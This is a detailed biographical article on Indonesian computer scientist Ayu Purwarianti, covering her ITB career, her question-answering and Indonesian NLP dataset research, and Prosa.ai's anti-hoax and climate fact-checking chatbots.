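# Ayu Purwarianti: a career in Indonesian language technology and AI policy

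## Education and career at Institut Teknologi Bandung

Ayu Purwarianti is an Indonesian computer scientist who teaches at the School of Electrical Engineering and Informatics (STEI) of Institut Teknologi Bandung (ITB), a public technical university. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that makes computers analyse and produce human language, and most of her research concerns Indonesian. She also co-founded the language-technology company Prosa.ai and helped write Indonesia's 2020 national AI strategy.

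### What her field involves

In Permana's article for the university's news service, *An ITB Lecturer Makes Development on Natural Language Processing*, Purwarianti explains how NLP software works. A program first splits a paragraph into sentences and then each sentence into words, a step called tokenization. In syntax analysis, it labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and builds a tree of the relations between the words. In semantic analysis, it then works out what the words mean together.

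Tokenization splits the Indonesian sentence *Ayah membaca koran* ("Father reads the newspaper") into three words. Syntax analysis then marks *membaca* as a verb, with *ayah* as its subject and *koran* as its object, and semantic analysis identifies an act of reading, with a reader and a thing read. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake carries into later steps. Developers therefore have to build the basic tools first, a point also made in Permana's article.

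Programmers can write the rules for each step by hand, or give a program examples (the training data) and let it extract the patterns. Purwarianti mostly uses the second method, machine learning, because a trained program can make predictions about words that never appeared in its training data. It might label an unfamiliar word beginning with *me-* as a verb, since many Indonesian verbs begin that way. But someone has to collect and label the examples, which is a serious obstacle for a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, annotated data or software for building language technology.

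Permana's article describes the field before ChatGPT. By August 2025, Purwarianti was explaining generative models to the public. *AI For Humanity* (Purwarianti, 2025), her slides for a talk on AI and public communication, shows a model producing the slogan "Indonesia Emas 2045" ("Golden Indonesia 2045") one word at a time, with each new word added to the input for the next. She labels the result a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. She warns that the model is not neutral, because its training data carry values, and that it can be wrong, because the data can contain errors.

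### Degrees and posts

Most of the dates in her career come from three sources. *Dr. Eng. Ayu Purwarianti, S.T, M.T* is her ITB staff page. *Ayu Purwarianti* is a biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. *Guest Talk "Laying the Foundation for AI in Education at ITB"* (2026) announces a lecture at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna).

| Years | Degree or post | Source |
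|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Bachelor's degree, ITB | ITB |
| 2002 | Master's degree, ITB | ITB |
| 2007 | Doctorate, Toyohashi University of Technology, Japan | ITB |
| 2012–2015 | Head of ITB's undergraduate informatics programme | WU Vienna |
| Since 2015 | Work for the engineering accreditation board IABEE | Underline |
| 2016–2018 | Chair, Indonesian Association for Computational Linguistics | Underline |
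| 2016–2020 | Head of STEI's doctoral programme | WU Vienna |
| 2017–2019 | Chair, Indonesian education chapter of the IEEE, the international engineers' society | Underline |
| 2019–2024 | Chair, ITB AI Center | WU Vienna |
| In post in April 2026 | Head of ITB's AI Laboratory; vice chair of its team on AI in education | WU Vienna |

Sources differ on when she began teaching. CompassList's *Ayu Purwarianti*, a short business profile, lists her as a lecturer in informatics at ITB since 2001, two years after her bachelor's degree. Underline dates her lecturing from her doctorate, which it places in December 2007. Both could be right if ITB hired her as a young graduate and she stayed on the staff while she took her master's degree and then went to Japan. This is a guess, and only CompassList gives the 2001 date.

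Permana traces her work on the Indonesian language to 1998, when she was still an undergraduate. She also chaired the informatics students' association at some point, according to *Head of Informatics Engineering Took Second Place on National Awards* (Ardiyansyah, 2014). Her doctoral dissertation at Toyohashi was on cross-language question answering, which means finding answers in documents written in a different language from the question.

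In 2014, two years into her term as head of the undergraduate programme, the programme won accreditation from ABET, an American non-profit body that checks degree courses against international standards. In October of that year, the Indonesian higher-education directorate gave her second place in its national award for heads of study programmes. Her competition paper, on continuous improvement, recommended forming a team to plan and supervise changes, carrying out the procedures, and doing so consistently. She had in mind the ASEAN Economic Community of 2015, which would put Indonesian graduates in competition with those of neighbouring countries. Ardiyansyah also describes a software course in which her programme's students wrote applications to help the Bandung city government manage its staff, property and parks.

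In that paper she pointed out that Indonesia had no accreditation body of this kind. A year later she was working with the Indonesian Accreditation Board for Engineering Education (IABEE). The ABET experience probably helped lead to this work, but the only evidence for the link is the order of events.

Her posts then began to overlap. For part of 2017 and 2018 she ran the doctoral programme and chaired both professional associations, and Prosa.ai dates from the same period. WAN-IFRA's *Ayu Purwarianti*, a speaker biography from the world association of news publishers, lists her as head of both the doctoral programme and the new AI Center, which dates the text to between August 2019 and 2020. Her association work continued after her terms as chair ended. *Ayu Purwarianti*, her author page in the ACL Anthology (the online archive of computational linguistics), lists her as one of seven editors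 of the proceedings of a large joint Asia-Pacific conference in 2023.

### The ITB AI Center

ITB established the centre on 16 August 2019, and Purwarianti chaired it from that month. According to ITB's *Center for Artificial Intelligence*, the centre is meant to produce research and products that benefit society, raise the quality of AI research across ITB's research groups, and work with industry, government and other institutes in Indonesia and abroad. It is also meant to promote AI education and public understanding of AI's uses.

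ITB's staff page lists a grant among Purwarianti's projects for each year from 2020 to 2022 under PUI-PT, a national programme that strengthens selected university research centres. The 2022 entry has the fullest title, which refers to a "University Center of Excellence" for AI in vision, NLP and big data analytics. The entries do not name the AI Center, but the grants very likely supported it, since she was its chair and the subjects match. The page does not give the amounts.

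The pandemic reached Indonesia in March 2020, when the centre was seven months old, and much of its visible output from the next two years concerned Covid-19. Purwarianti described several of the projects at a university event on 18 August, a Wednesday, which makes the year 2021. Permana, in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Research at ITB during COVID-19 Pandemic*, reports these:

- A "nowcasting" model of purchasing power, built with the national planning ministry, Bappenas. Nowcasting means estimating the present state of something before official figures arrive. The model used data on food and other goods to estimate what people in a given region could afford.
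- Camera software that detected crowds, measured the distance between people and checked for masks.
- A triage chatbot for hospital emergency rooms. It questioned patients and sorted them by urgency, so that staff and patients had less contact before treatment.
- Monitoring of social media, to gauge how the public received government policies and to find hoaxes.

An exhibition video that the centre showed earlier in 2021 added the detection of Covid-19 from CT scans and X-rays, and the detection of coughing, as Permana (2021), in *ITB AI Center Discussion*, reports. (The English article puts that webinar on "Friday, February 7", which was a Sunday. The writer or translator seems to have misread 2/7, since 2 July 2021 was a Friday.)

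It is hard to tell how well most of these systems worked or whether they were used. Both articles come from the university's own news service, and neither gives an accuracy figure or the name of a hospital that used the chatbot. The only clear deployment was on campus, where ITB ran the crowd detector on some of its security cameras.

ITB's staff page also lists projects from these years that were unrelated to language or the pandemic: AI for fish farming with the company eFishery (2022), finding gravitational lenses in galaxy surveys (2023) and predicting which proteins bind to DNA (2023). The page does not separate projects she led from those she joined, and in a field like astronomy she may well have supplied the machine learning for someone else's study.

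The centre took on a new public role in the spring of 2023 because of ChatGPT. In *The Future of ChatGPT According to an ITB AI Expert*, Permana identifies Purwarianti as the centre's head and reports her advice to use the tool, learn to write good prompts, and check its answers before relying on them. She also warned that faked videos of politicians could be used in smear campaigns. On 27 May 2023, she spoke for the centre at a forum of ITB's professors. According to Permana (2023) in *ITB Professors’ Forum*, she proposed six principles for managing AI: usefulness, safety and security, accountability, fairness, competence, and governance control.

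She left the chair in 2024, according to WU Vienna. Her successor was Nugraha Priya Utama, a STEI lecturer. STEI ITB's *Nugraha Priya Utama in the Webinar on Using AI-Computer Vision to Monitor* (2020) reports his talk at the centre's webinar of 20 May 2020, on using computer vision to monitor public behaviour during the pandemic. Adam Rizal names him as head of the centre in the Indonesian technology magazine InfoKomputer. Rizal's article is undated, but it links to a story that calls the communications ministry Kominfo, a name the ministry dropped in October 2024. The handover therefore probably happened before that month, though the link is weak evidence and the exact date is unknown.

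In March 2026, ITB's directory of research centres still listed Purwarianti as head of the centre, but the directory is almost certainly out of date. Her own slides from August 2025 describe her only as a researcher there, as does *Keynote Speakers*, the programme of a 2026 conference at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia.

### Academic rank

In June 2026, ITB's staff page listed Purwarianti as *lektor kepala*, an Indonesian academic rank above *asisten ahli* and *lektor* and below *guru besar*, or full professor. WAN-IFRA calls her an associate professor, the usual English equivalent. A German government website calls her "Prof.", which overstates her rank.

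There is no sign that she has since been promoted to full professor. In September 2026, STEI ITB's *Faculty Members of the Informatics Research Group* listed her as "Dr.Eng." and a colleague in the same group as "Prof." WU Vienna and UTM also call her "Dr." in 2026. A promotion late in the year is possible, because ITB can be slow to update its pages, as the directory of centres shows. The German title may be a courtesy, since people in many countries address associate professors as "Professor".

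WU Vienna credits Purwarianti with more than 200 publications in the Scopus database, over 4,000 citations and an h-index of 26, meaning that 26 of her papers have at least 26 citations each.

### Current work

Mental health is the most prominent subject among her newest projects. For 2026, ITB lists a chatbot that screens people for mental-health conditions, a model that classifies the severity of a disorder from text, and an application for students. The application combines art and photo therapy with the DASS-21, a standard 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. These projects build partly on a 2025 project that developed a system to record several kinds of data at once for detecting anxiety.

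Other projects are closer to her older interests. In 2025 she worked on aspect-based sentiment analysis for low-resource languages. This method can separate praise for a hotel's rooms from a complaint about its food, rather than scoring the whole review as good or bad. Another 2025 project, "Toward Efficient Inference in Multilingual LLMs through Indonesian as Lingua Franca", appears from its title to use Indonesian as a bridge between languages inside a large language model. A 2026 ITB project on automatic summarization uses a neural network to turn a graph of information into text.

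She also still builds chatbots. One project from 2025 develops customer-service agents, programs that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Another develops an education chatbot using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to write the answer. ITB lists only titles and years for all of these, which show what she works on but not how well any of it performs.

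Her institutional work has moved towards teaching. She is vice chair of ITB's Team for AI in Education Transformation, and her lecture in Vienna covered what the university has done so far. ITB has drawn up guidelines on generative AI for students and lecturers and added rules on AI use to course syllabi. It also requires every student to take a course in data and AI literacy. The literacy teaching began in the first semester of 2024/2025, according to *ITB Lecturer Discusses AI Integration in Education at AIIS 2024* (Hafizh, 2024). It is unclear how much Purwarianti herself contributed to these measures, because in Hafizh's article another STEI lecturer, Allya Paramita Koesoema, presented the plans.

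The programme's research is closer to her specialism. WU Vienna's summary of the lecture mentions tutoring systems for language learning in low-resource settings and chatbots that help students plan their studies. ITB is also working on speech recognition so that students with impaired hearing can follow lectures, and on synthetic speech for visually impaired students taking examinations. Many of these tools were still under development in April 2026.

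Her 2025 slides also list two roles outside the university, as adviser to the Indonesia AI Institute and as deputy chair of KORIKA, which brings government, universities, industry and communities together on AI research and innovation.

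## Research on question answering and data for Indonesian languages

Purwarianti's doctoral research was on systems that answer questions asked in Indonesian. These systems return a specific answer, like a name or a date, rather than a list of documents, as a search engine does. Her dissertation had three parts, which Underline lists by document language as Indonesian, English and Japanese. The English and Japanese parts are cross-language question answering, which helps Indonesian readers when a fact appears only in a foreign newspaper.

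The main obstacle was that Indonesian was a low-resource language, meaning that it had little data and few tools, regardless of how many people spoke it. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) report in *IndoPref* that Indonesian has over 200 million speakers but is badly underrepresented in one kind of data for language models. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out that a lack of funding, infrastructure or linguistic expertise can make the shortage worse. Some tools are also harder to build without others. For example, a program that recognizes names makes it easier to build one that answers "who" questions.

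Purwarianti's solution was to rely as little as possible on tools for Indonesian and to use the better ones available for the language of the documents.

### The Indonesian–English system

She built the English version at Toyohashi with Masatoshi Tsuchiya and Seiichi Nakagawa. Their paper, *Indonesian-English Cross Language Question Answering*, describes four modules that run one after another.

The question analyser identifies what kind of answer the user wants. Hand-written rules pick out the question word, the keywords and the "question focus", which is usually the noun the question is about. A support vector machine (SVM) then sorts the question into one of six classes: person, organization, location, quantity, date or name. An SVM is a classifier trained by treating each example as a point, with the example's features as coordinates, and finding the boundary that separates the classes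 by the widest margin. A new question's class depends on which side of the boundary it falls on.

Some question words are enough to determine the class. For example, a question with *kapan* ("when") is about a date. But *apa* ("what") can be used to ask about almost anything, so the classifier also needs information about what sort of thing the focus is. For English, the team could look this up in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. For Indonesian, they counted word pairs, or bigrams. They chose some typical words for each class and measured how often the focus occurred together with them in ordinary Indonesian text, which takes much less work to prepare than more training questions because it doesn't have to be labeled.

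One question in their data is *Apa nama kartu identifikasi bagi para sopir taksi di Jepang?* ("What is the name ..."). The focus, *kartu* ("card"), formed pairs with ten of the words for the name class, two for location, one for person and none for the other classes. The SVM narrowly classified the question as "name", with a score of 0.33 against 0.26 for organization.

The keyword translator looks up native Indonesian words in a dictionary of about 29,000 entries from BPPT, Indonesia's government technology agency. It keeps English words as they are if they occur in the English documents. For borrowed words, it applies spelling rules, such as changing *si* to *cy*, which turns *agensi* into "agency". Only 153 of the 3,706 different keywords in the team's questions remained without a translation.

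The passage retriever puts all the possible translations into one search query, so it doesn't have to choose one. It ranks texts by inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives rare words more weight. In its usual form, a word's IDF is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 17,741 articles, a word that occurs in ten of them scores about 7.5, and one that occurs in half of them scores 0.7. The retriever keeps documents that score more than half the top score, then takes the passages with the three highest scores.

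The answer finder was the most unusual module. Purwarianti's team trained a second SVM to go through a passage word by word and mark each word as the beginning of an answer, inside one, or outside it. Most systems of the time instead labelled the names in the documents as people, places and so on, then looked for a label that matched the question class. The SVM used, among other things, the word's part of speech, its distance in WordNet from 25 broad categories, its similarity to the question's keywords, and the question class. The class helps when a translation is ambiguous. *Posisi* ("position") can mean a place or a job, and if the analyser has put a question about George W. Bush's earlier *posisi* in the "name" class, the answer finder will avoid places.

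The following example uses a real question from the team's data, *Di provinsi manakah Tokaimura terletak?* ("In which prefecture is Tokaimura?"), but the steps and the newspaper sentence are made up.

1. **Question analyser.** The rules pick out *manakah* ("which") as the question word and *provinsi* as the focus. The keywords are *provinsi*, *Tokaimura* and *terletak*. The SVM chooses the class "location".
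2. **Keyword translator.** The dictionary gives "province" and "located". It has no entry for "Tokaimura", but the word occurs in the English newspaper, so the system keeps it.
3. **Passage retriever.** The search finds "The accident happened in Tokaimura, Ibaraki Prefecture." The newspaper has "prefecture" where the dictionary gave "province", but "Tokaimura" is rare enough to bring up the passage anyway.
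4. **Answer finder.** The second SVM marks "Ibaraki" as the beginning of an answer, "Prefecture" as the inside, and all the other words as outside. The system returns "Ibaraki Prefecture".

### How well it worked

The team had to make its own data, so it asked 16 Indonesian students (18, according to the later journal article) to read English articles from the *Daily Yomiuri*, a Japanese newspaper, and write Indonesian questions about them. This produced 2,837 questions, of which the team used 2,553 for training and 284 for testing.

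| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Question in the right class | 95.84% of all 2,837 |
| Answer somewhere in the retrieved passages | 201 of 284 (70.8%) |
| Correct answer ranked first | 64 of 284 (22.54%) |
| Correct answer in the top five | 90 of 284 (31.69%) |

Question classification was highly accurate except for questions whose answers were organizations, where the SVM got 401 of 475 right. A question that begins with "who says" can have a company or a ministry as its answer, and even a human reader could not tell in advance. The later stages were less accurate. The retriever missed the answer for 83 questions, and only about one in eight of the passages it returned contained an answer. When the retrieved passages did contain the answer, the answer finder ranked it first less than a third of the time.

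The students' questions also contained some noise. The expected answer to the taxi question is "Shigematsu Kan", but in the passage this appears to be the driver's name on the card, not the name of the card.

Two earlier Indonesian–English systems had done much worse. One by Mirna Adriani and a colleague got 2 of 200 questions right in a European evaluation in 2005, and another by a team that included Adriani got 14 right a year later. Both relied on machine translation software, which produces only one translation. But the questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

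NTCIR is a Japanese series of evaluations in which research groups test their systems on shared data. According to NTCIR, its 2005 round had 200 questions for each language pair and counted only the top answer. For *A Machine Learning Approach for an Indonesian-English Cross Language Question Answering System* (November 2007), Purwarianti, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa translated the English versions of the questions into Indonesian and ran their own system on them. Their system beat all the Japanese–English and Chinese–English entries except one, which used three dictionaries.

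The winner was almost certainly the system from the Japanese telecoms company NTT. Its three dictionaries had about 1.25 million entries in total, over forty times as many as Purwarianti's, and it led the Japanese–English task with 31.5%. That score is not comparable with her 22.54%, which comes from the students' questions. Scores in this evaluation were generally low. Lin, Shima and colleagues report 10.0% from English into Japanese and 7.5% from English into Chinese in *CMU JAVELIN System for NTCIR5 CLQA1*, though these tasks involved far larger document collections.

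Second place is impressive for such a small dictionary, but the comparison probably makes the Indonesian system look better than it was. The team ran its test after the 2005 results were out. It had also collected 2,553 training questions about the same newspaper, while NTCIR gave the Japanese–English entrants 300 sample questions. One entrant, Yutaka Sasaki, used a similar method for finding answers, trained it on 300 questions and got 2 of 200 right. Sasaki's system differed in other ways, such as its lack of question classes, but the extra training data probably explains a good part of the gap.

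### Japanese and Indonesian documents

For Japanese documents, the team again relied on tools for the documents' language. Purwarianti, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa (2006), in *Indonesian-Japanese CLIR Using Only Limited Resource*, used an existing Japanese system for the search and worked only on translating the query. Purwarianti, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa (2007), in *Indonesian-Japanese Transitive Translation using English for CLIR*, translated from Indonesian to English and then from English to Japanese, and also tried combining this method with direct translation. Going through English makes larger dictionaries available, but a word like *posisi* can be mistranslated at either step.

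Back in Bandung, Purwarianti returned to Indonesian documents. *Study and Implementation of Monolingual Approach on Indonesian Question Answering* (Zulen and Purwarianti, 2011) describes a system that searched about 150,000 documents from Indonesian Wikipedia. It classified questions with hand-written rules instead of an SVM, and the rules classified all 169 test questions correctly. Zulen and Purwarianti also had to write their own program for recognizing Indonesian names.

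The system's mean reciprocal rank was 0.62 on factual questions and 0.81 on questions that asked for a definition, a reason or a method. This measure gives each question 1 point if the correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, then averages the points. The second kind of question was easier in one way, because the system only had to return the right paragraph, not the exact words.

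### From single systems to shared datasets

During the 2010s, Purwarianti co-wrote papers on many of the missing tools. The computer science bibliography dblp lists work on recognizing names (2016), parsing Indonesian sentences (2017) and reducing Sundanese words to their stems (2018). In 2016, she, Lisa Madlberger and Ade Romadhony also presented a mobile tool for annotating text collaboratively, in a paper whose title includes *gotong royong*, the Indonesian tradition of mutual help.

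From 2020 she took part in larger collaborations that produced benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and test data that anyone can use to score a model. Without benchmarks, each team tests on its own data, as hers did in 2007, and nobody can properly compare the results.

In *IndoNLU*, Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues (2020) assembled twelve tasks for understanding Indonesian, from classifying single sentences to labelling the words in sentence pairs. They also released Indo4B, a large collection of text from news, blogs, social media and websites, and IndoBERT, a set of language models trained on it. They ran baseline models on all twelve tasks, which gave later researchers scores to compare against.

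A year later, Cahyawijaya, Winata and colleagues (2021) introduced *IndoNLG*, which did the same for generating text and added Javanese and Sundanese. Its six tasks are summarization, question answering, casual conversation, and translation for three language pairs. Their models, IndoBART and IndoGPT, were competitive with mBART-large, a multilingual model with five times as many parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). The researchers took this as evidence in favor of training on closely related languages. Models have since grown much larger, so the scores are now out of date.

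Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) mostly gathered existing data for *NusaCrowd*. They brought together 137 datasets, some previously not public, and wrote 118 standardized data loaders, small programs that read the data into a common format. They checked the quality of the data by hand and automatically. They then used the collection to create the first tests of how models handle Indonesian and the country's local languages without task-specific training, and the first speech recognition benchmark across these languages.

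### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Purwarianti is the first author of *NusaDialogue* (Purwarianti, Adhista and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of dialogues with summaries in Minangkabau, Balinese and Buginese. The dataset covers 17 topics and 185 subtopics, and 73 native speakers served as annotators. A medium-sized Indonesian model fine-tuned, or trained further, on this data did significantly better than much larger multilingual models prompted with few or no examples. The paper appeared at a January 2025 workshop on Southeast Asian languages that Purwarianti helped organize (Wijaya, Aji and colleagues, 2025).

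IndoPref covers a later stage of building a language model, when developers use people's preferences between answers to judge or improve the model. Wiyono and colleagues wrote 522 prompts in Indonesian, gave them to five models and collected 4,099 human judgements of which of two answers was better. Most earlier multilingual datasets were translations from English, which can sound unnatural and miss cultural context.

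In *WorldCuisines*, Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2025) tested models that process both images and text on questions about photographs of food, such as what a dish is called or where it comes from. The dataset extends well beyond Indonesia, with over a million items in 30 languages and dialects. Models did better when the question gave the correct location and worse when the context was misleading. They also had trouble identifying specific regional cuisines.

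Other papers from 2025 aim to save computing power. According to its dblp listing, *QLESS*, by Moses Ananta, Purwarianti and three others, presents a method for choosing the most valuable training examples when fine-tuning a large language model. It uses quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. *MLKV*, by Zuhri, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), cuts the working memory a model needs while it writes to as little as a sixth of what an earlier method required, with little loss of quality in tests on a small model with 160 million parameters.

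Since many of these papers have long author lists, her place in them matters:

| Paper | Purwarianti's place |
|---|---|
| IndoNLU (2020) | Last of 11 |
| IndoNLG (2021) | 11th of 12 |
| NusaCrowd (2023) | Last of 48 |
| NusaDialogue (2025) | First of 8 |
| IndoPref (2025) | Third of 4 |
| WorldCuisines (2025) | 46th of 51 |
| QLESS (2025) | Fourth of 5 |

In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often a senior adviser. By this convention, Purwarianti led NusaDialogue and probably advised on IndoNLU and NusaCrowd. Samuel Cahyawijaya, the first author of both IndoNLG and NusaCrowd, had already published with her in 2018, which is consistent with an advisory role. Her position in the WorldCuisines author list shows only that she took part.

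As of May 2026, the ACL Anthology listed no paper by her from that year. It covers only computational linguistics, and many of the year's conferences were still to come, so she may well have published since.

### How current models handle regional languages

Indonesia has more than 700 languages, and language models used to be very poor at writing even those with many speakers. The Carnegie Endowment describes a test from 2024 or earlier in which ChatGPT correctly translated 9 of 30 sentences from Sundanese into English, but none of 30 from English into Sundanese.

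Current models can write in some regional languages, but they still lapse into other languages. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (October 2026) includes tests of Claude, GPT and Gemini models in Minangkabau, a language of West Sumatra. The table gives the off-target rate, the share of output not in the intended language, for models with their "thinking" mode on.

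| Model | Plain request | With examples | With curated vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 27.9% | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT | 31.0% | 19.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 22.2% | 12.2% | 4.5% |

Vocabulary chosen by people therefore still helps a great deal, even with models far larger than any Purwarianti had in 2007. It may slightly reduce fluency, since Gemini's fluency rating fell from 4.87 to 4.55 in one setting.

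Many tools scored close to zero on *NUSAAKSARA*, a benchmark of eight traditional scripts across seven languages. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better. But one of the scripts, Lampung, was not in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character, so software had no common way to store it as text.

For most of Indonesia's 700 languages, there is little evidence either way. *LoraxBench* (2025) covers 20 of them, and the big international benchmarks include only a small fraction. In March 2026, *MATH-IDN* (Xiao, Ni'mah and colleagues) still described mathematical reasoning in low-resource languages as underexplored.

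Researchers continue to use data that Purwarianti helped create. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), another October paper, uses NusaWrites, a 2023 collection of texts in regional languages on which she was 17th of 18 authors. Baseline scores on that collection vary widely by language, so the Minangkabau results are weak evidence of how well models would do in Balinese or Buginese.

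## Prosa.ai and its fact-checking chatbots

Around 2018, Purwarianti, Dessi Puji Lestari and Teguh Eko Budiarto founded Prosa.ai, a Bandung company that sold software for processing Indonesian text and speech. It built two chatbots for checking dubious claims, one with the communications ministry in 2019 and one about climate change in 2024. Prosa.ai closed after a larger firm bought it, as Purwarianti confirmed in The Sociable's *Preserving Indonesia’s native languages with an AI dataset, blueprint for future projects* (2026).

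### Founding, money and products

Prosa grew out of its founders' research, according to DailySocial's *Prosa.ai Receives Series A Funding from GDP Venture*. For example, ITB lists a 2016 project of Purwarianti's for software that would take the minutes of meetings by combining speech recognition, machine translation and automatic summarization. Prosa later sold a meeting transcriber called Meemo. It is unclear whether Meemo used any of the project's code or only the idea.

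Budiarto became chief executive. Li reports in *Prosa.ai trains systems to process human speech in Bahasa Indonesia* that he had spent more than seven years as managing director of a Tokyo telecoms company and had noticed that Indonesian firms struggled to build their own software for text and speech. Of the other two founders, Lestari was chief scientist for speech, according to The Jakarta Post's *Dessi Puji Lestari*, and Purwarianti was chief scientist for text.

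Most sources date Prosa.ai to 2018, but according to CompassList's profile of Purwarianti, she joined it in December 2017. The founders may have started work shortly before they registered the company.

Prosa received its first outside funding in 2018 from Kaskus, an Indonesian online forum. Kaskus was in the portfolio of GDP Venture, an Indonesian investment firm, which then led a larger round. Prosa announced that round on 20 June 2019 but did not disclose the amount. Prosa's board included On Lee, the chief technology officer of both GDP Venture and a related company, GDP Labs.

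Prosa's products included customer-service chatbots, speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs, and voice biometrics, which confirm a person's identity from their voice. Most of its revenue came from an application programming interface (API) that let other programs send text to Prosa for analysis. A shop's software, for example, could send customer reviews and get back a label for each one, such as "positive" or "negative". From 2021 the company also sold text-to-speech software to individuals, starting at 50,000 rupiah (about $3.50) a month.

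At the end of 2021, Budiarto told Li that business had grown by 50% in a year and that the company would soon be profitable. He planned to raise another round of funding by mid-2022, though it is unclear whether he succeeded. He also said that tests had shown Prosa's engine was more accurate in Indonesian than local and global competitors. The company ran those tests itself, and Li's article gives no scores.

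### The 2019 anti-hoax chatbot

On 12 April 2019, five days before Indonesia's national elections, the communications ministry launched a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram to help people check rumours. *Gov't Launches Anti-Hoaxes Chatbot* (2019), by the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, names Prosa as the developer. In Indonesia, "hoax" is an everyday word for any false news.

Someone who received a forwarded message claiming, for example, that polling stations would close at ten in the morning could paste the text into a chat with the bot or type a few keywords. The bot compared the text with the ministry's database of false and misleading stories. If it predicted that the message was false, it replied with articles that countered the claim.

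The database came from the ministry's AIS system, which searched the internet around the clock and had a verification team of 100 people. According to the national news agency ANTARA (2019), the minister had set up the team in January 2018 to check online content, including terrorism, pornography and gambling.

Putera (2019), in *Prosa.ai and Indonesian ministry fight fake news with "anti-hoax" chatbot*, describes how people reviewed messages for which the bot found no match. The system added each message to the ministry's database, and journalists from media companies backed by GDP Venture, such as Kumparan, Beritagar and IDN Media, reviewed it on a forum that the ministry moderated. Fact-checking organizations also took part, including Mafindo, the Indonesian Anti-Slander Society. The ministry then decided whether the message was misinformation and updated the database so that the bot could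 answer the next person who asked.

The AI therefore only had to recognize claims that people had already checked. Budiarto said that it could not tell by itself whether a text was false. Even this is difficult, because a rumour's wording changes as people pass it on, and a correction can look almost identical to the rumour. For example, "polling stations will *not* close at ten" differs from the false version by one word. The news reports from 2019 do not explain how Prosa dealt with these problems.

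The design had two other weaknesses. A new rumour had no entry in the database until someone reviewed it, and it is unclear how long that took. Five days before an election, even a short delay could matter. The bot also read only text, so users had to describe a picture or video in words. Putera points out that many disinformation campaigns used doctored images. Budiarto hoped to add photo checking by the end of 2019.

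The ministry expected to bring the service to WhatsApp and LINE, another messaging app, within a week or two, but it took longer. In late August, Wira (2019) reported in *AI-powered Hoax Intel enters the fray against online hoaxes* that the chatbot was running on LINE and Telegram, and that Prosa was still working on the WhatsApp version. By then the company was calling the platform behind the chatbot Hoax Intel.

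Budiarto spoke for Prosa in the news coverage, and there is no public account of what Purwarianti did on the chatbot. As chief scientist for text, she probably supervised the language processing.

Her university work on hoaxes is better documented. ITB lists a 2020 project under her name to research and develop an Indonesian anti-hoax system. For 2021, it lists two more projects, an anti-hoax system using AI and a system for managing an anti-hoax database, and a copyright for an application that monitors hoaxes on Twitter. The titles do not mention Prosa or the ministry, so this work may have been separate from the chatbot.

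A 2022 project on Covid-19 hoaxes went beyond matching by using natural language inference, in which a program judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In principle, this could let software tell a rumour from its correction. The project also used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things.

### Who decides what is false

The most questionable part of the 2019 design is that the ministry had the final say. Many political rumours concern the government, and the minister served a president who was standing for re-election that week. If officials had labelled an embarrassing but true report a hoax, the chatbot would have repeated the label to anyone who asked.

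There is no evidence that this happened. The chatbot only gave advice, and users could read the articles it sent and make up their own minds. But sharing false news could already lead to legal trouble, and that gives an official label more weight than a newspaper's opinion. Nieman Lab's *This citizen-run organization is teaching thousands of Indonesians to fact-check* reports that Mafindo ran fact-checking workshops for housewives in 2019 after a few women were arrested for sharing fake news.

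Santi Indra Astuti, a Mafindo board member, said at a World Health Organization event in 2021 that solutions to misinformation should "avoid government intervention as much as possible." Astuti was stating the group's general position, not commenting on Prosa's chatbot. Mafindo accepts no government money, but it worked with the government's Covid-19 task force and helped with verification for the chatbot.

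Indonesia already had an example of fact-checking without a ministry in charge. In May 2018, 22 news organizations and several associations, including Mafindo, launched a joint site called Cekfakta ahead of the same elections, according to The Jakarta Post's *Press, societies launch antihoax website* (2018). Mafindo later built its own WhatsApp chatbot.

Involving the government still has some merit. It already had a large team at work, and it is the best source on some questions, such as when polling stations close. It is a poor judge, though, of whether one of its own ministers has taken a bribe. A chatbot could handle these two kinds of question differently, but the ministry made the final decision on both.

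Neither Purwarianti nor Prosa seems to have replied to this concern directly. The closest answer is Budiarto's remark to Wira in August 2019 that the database drew on trusted online media and fact-checkers like Mafindo as well as the ministry. More sources would make it harder for one institution to add a false label unnoticed, but Budiarto did not say who would decide if the ministry and Mafindo disagreed.

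### FaktaIklim

Prosa's second fact-checker, FaktaIklim ("Climate Facts"), came out in 2024 and was available on Telegram and on a website. The company built it with the planning ministry (Bappenas) and FAIR Forward, an AI programme run by the German development agency GIZ. *Data vs. disinformation*, an article on the German development ministry's BMZ Digital site, describes how FaktaIklim works.

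| | Anti-hoax chatbot (2019) | FaktaIklim (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any dubious claim | Climate change |
| Languages | Indonesian | Indonesian, Minangkabau, Balinese, Buginese |
| Answer | Articles countering the claim, if it seems false | True, false, misleading or unverifiable, with links to references |
| Compared with | The ministry's database; later also media and fact-checkers | Information from government agencies, newsrooms and research institutions |
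| Human reviewers | Journalists and fact-checkers, with the ministry deciding | Prosa's own verification team |

FaktaIklim builds on a study of climate misinformation by the Center for Digital Society at Universitas Gadjah Mada (UGM). The centre's *Tackling Climate Crisis Misinformation in Indonesia* (2024) argues that people often regard such misinformation as harmless because its risks are less visible than those of false claims about Covid-19 or politics. UGM reports that 24.2% of respondents in the centre's research believed a global elite was behind the climate crisis. Another myth is that volcanic eruptions cause global warming.

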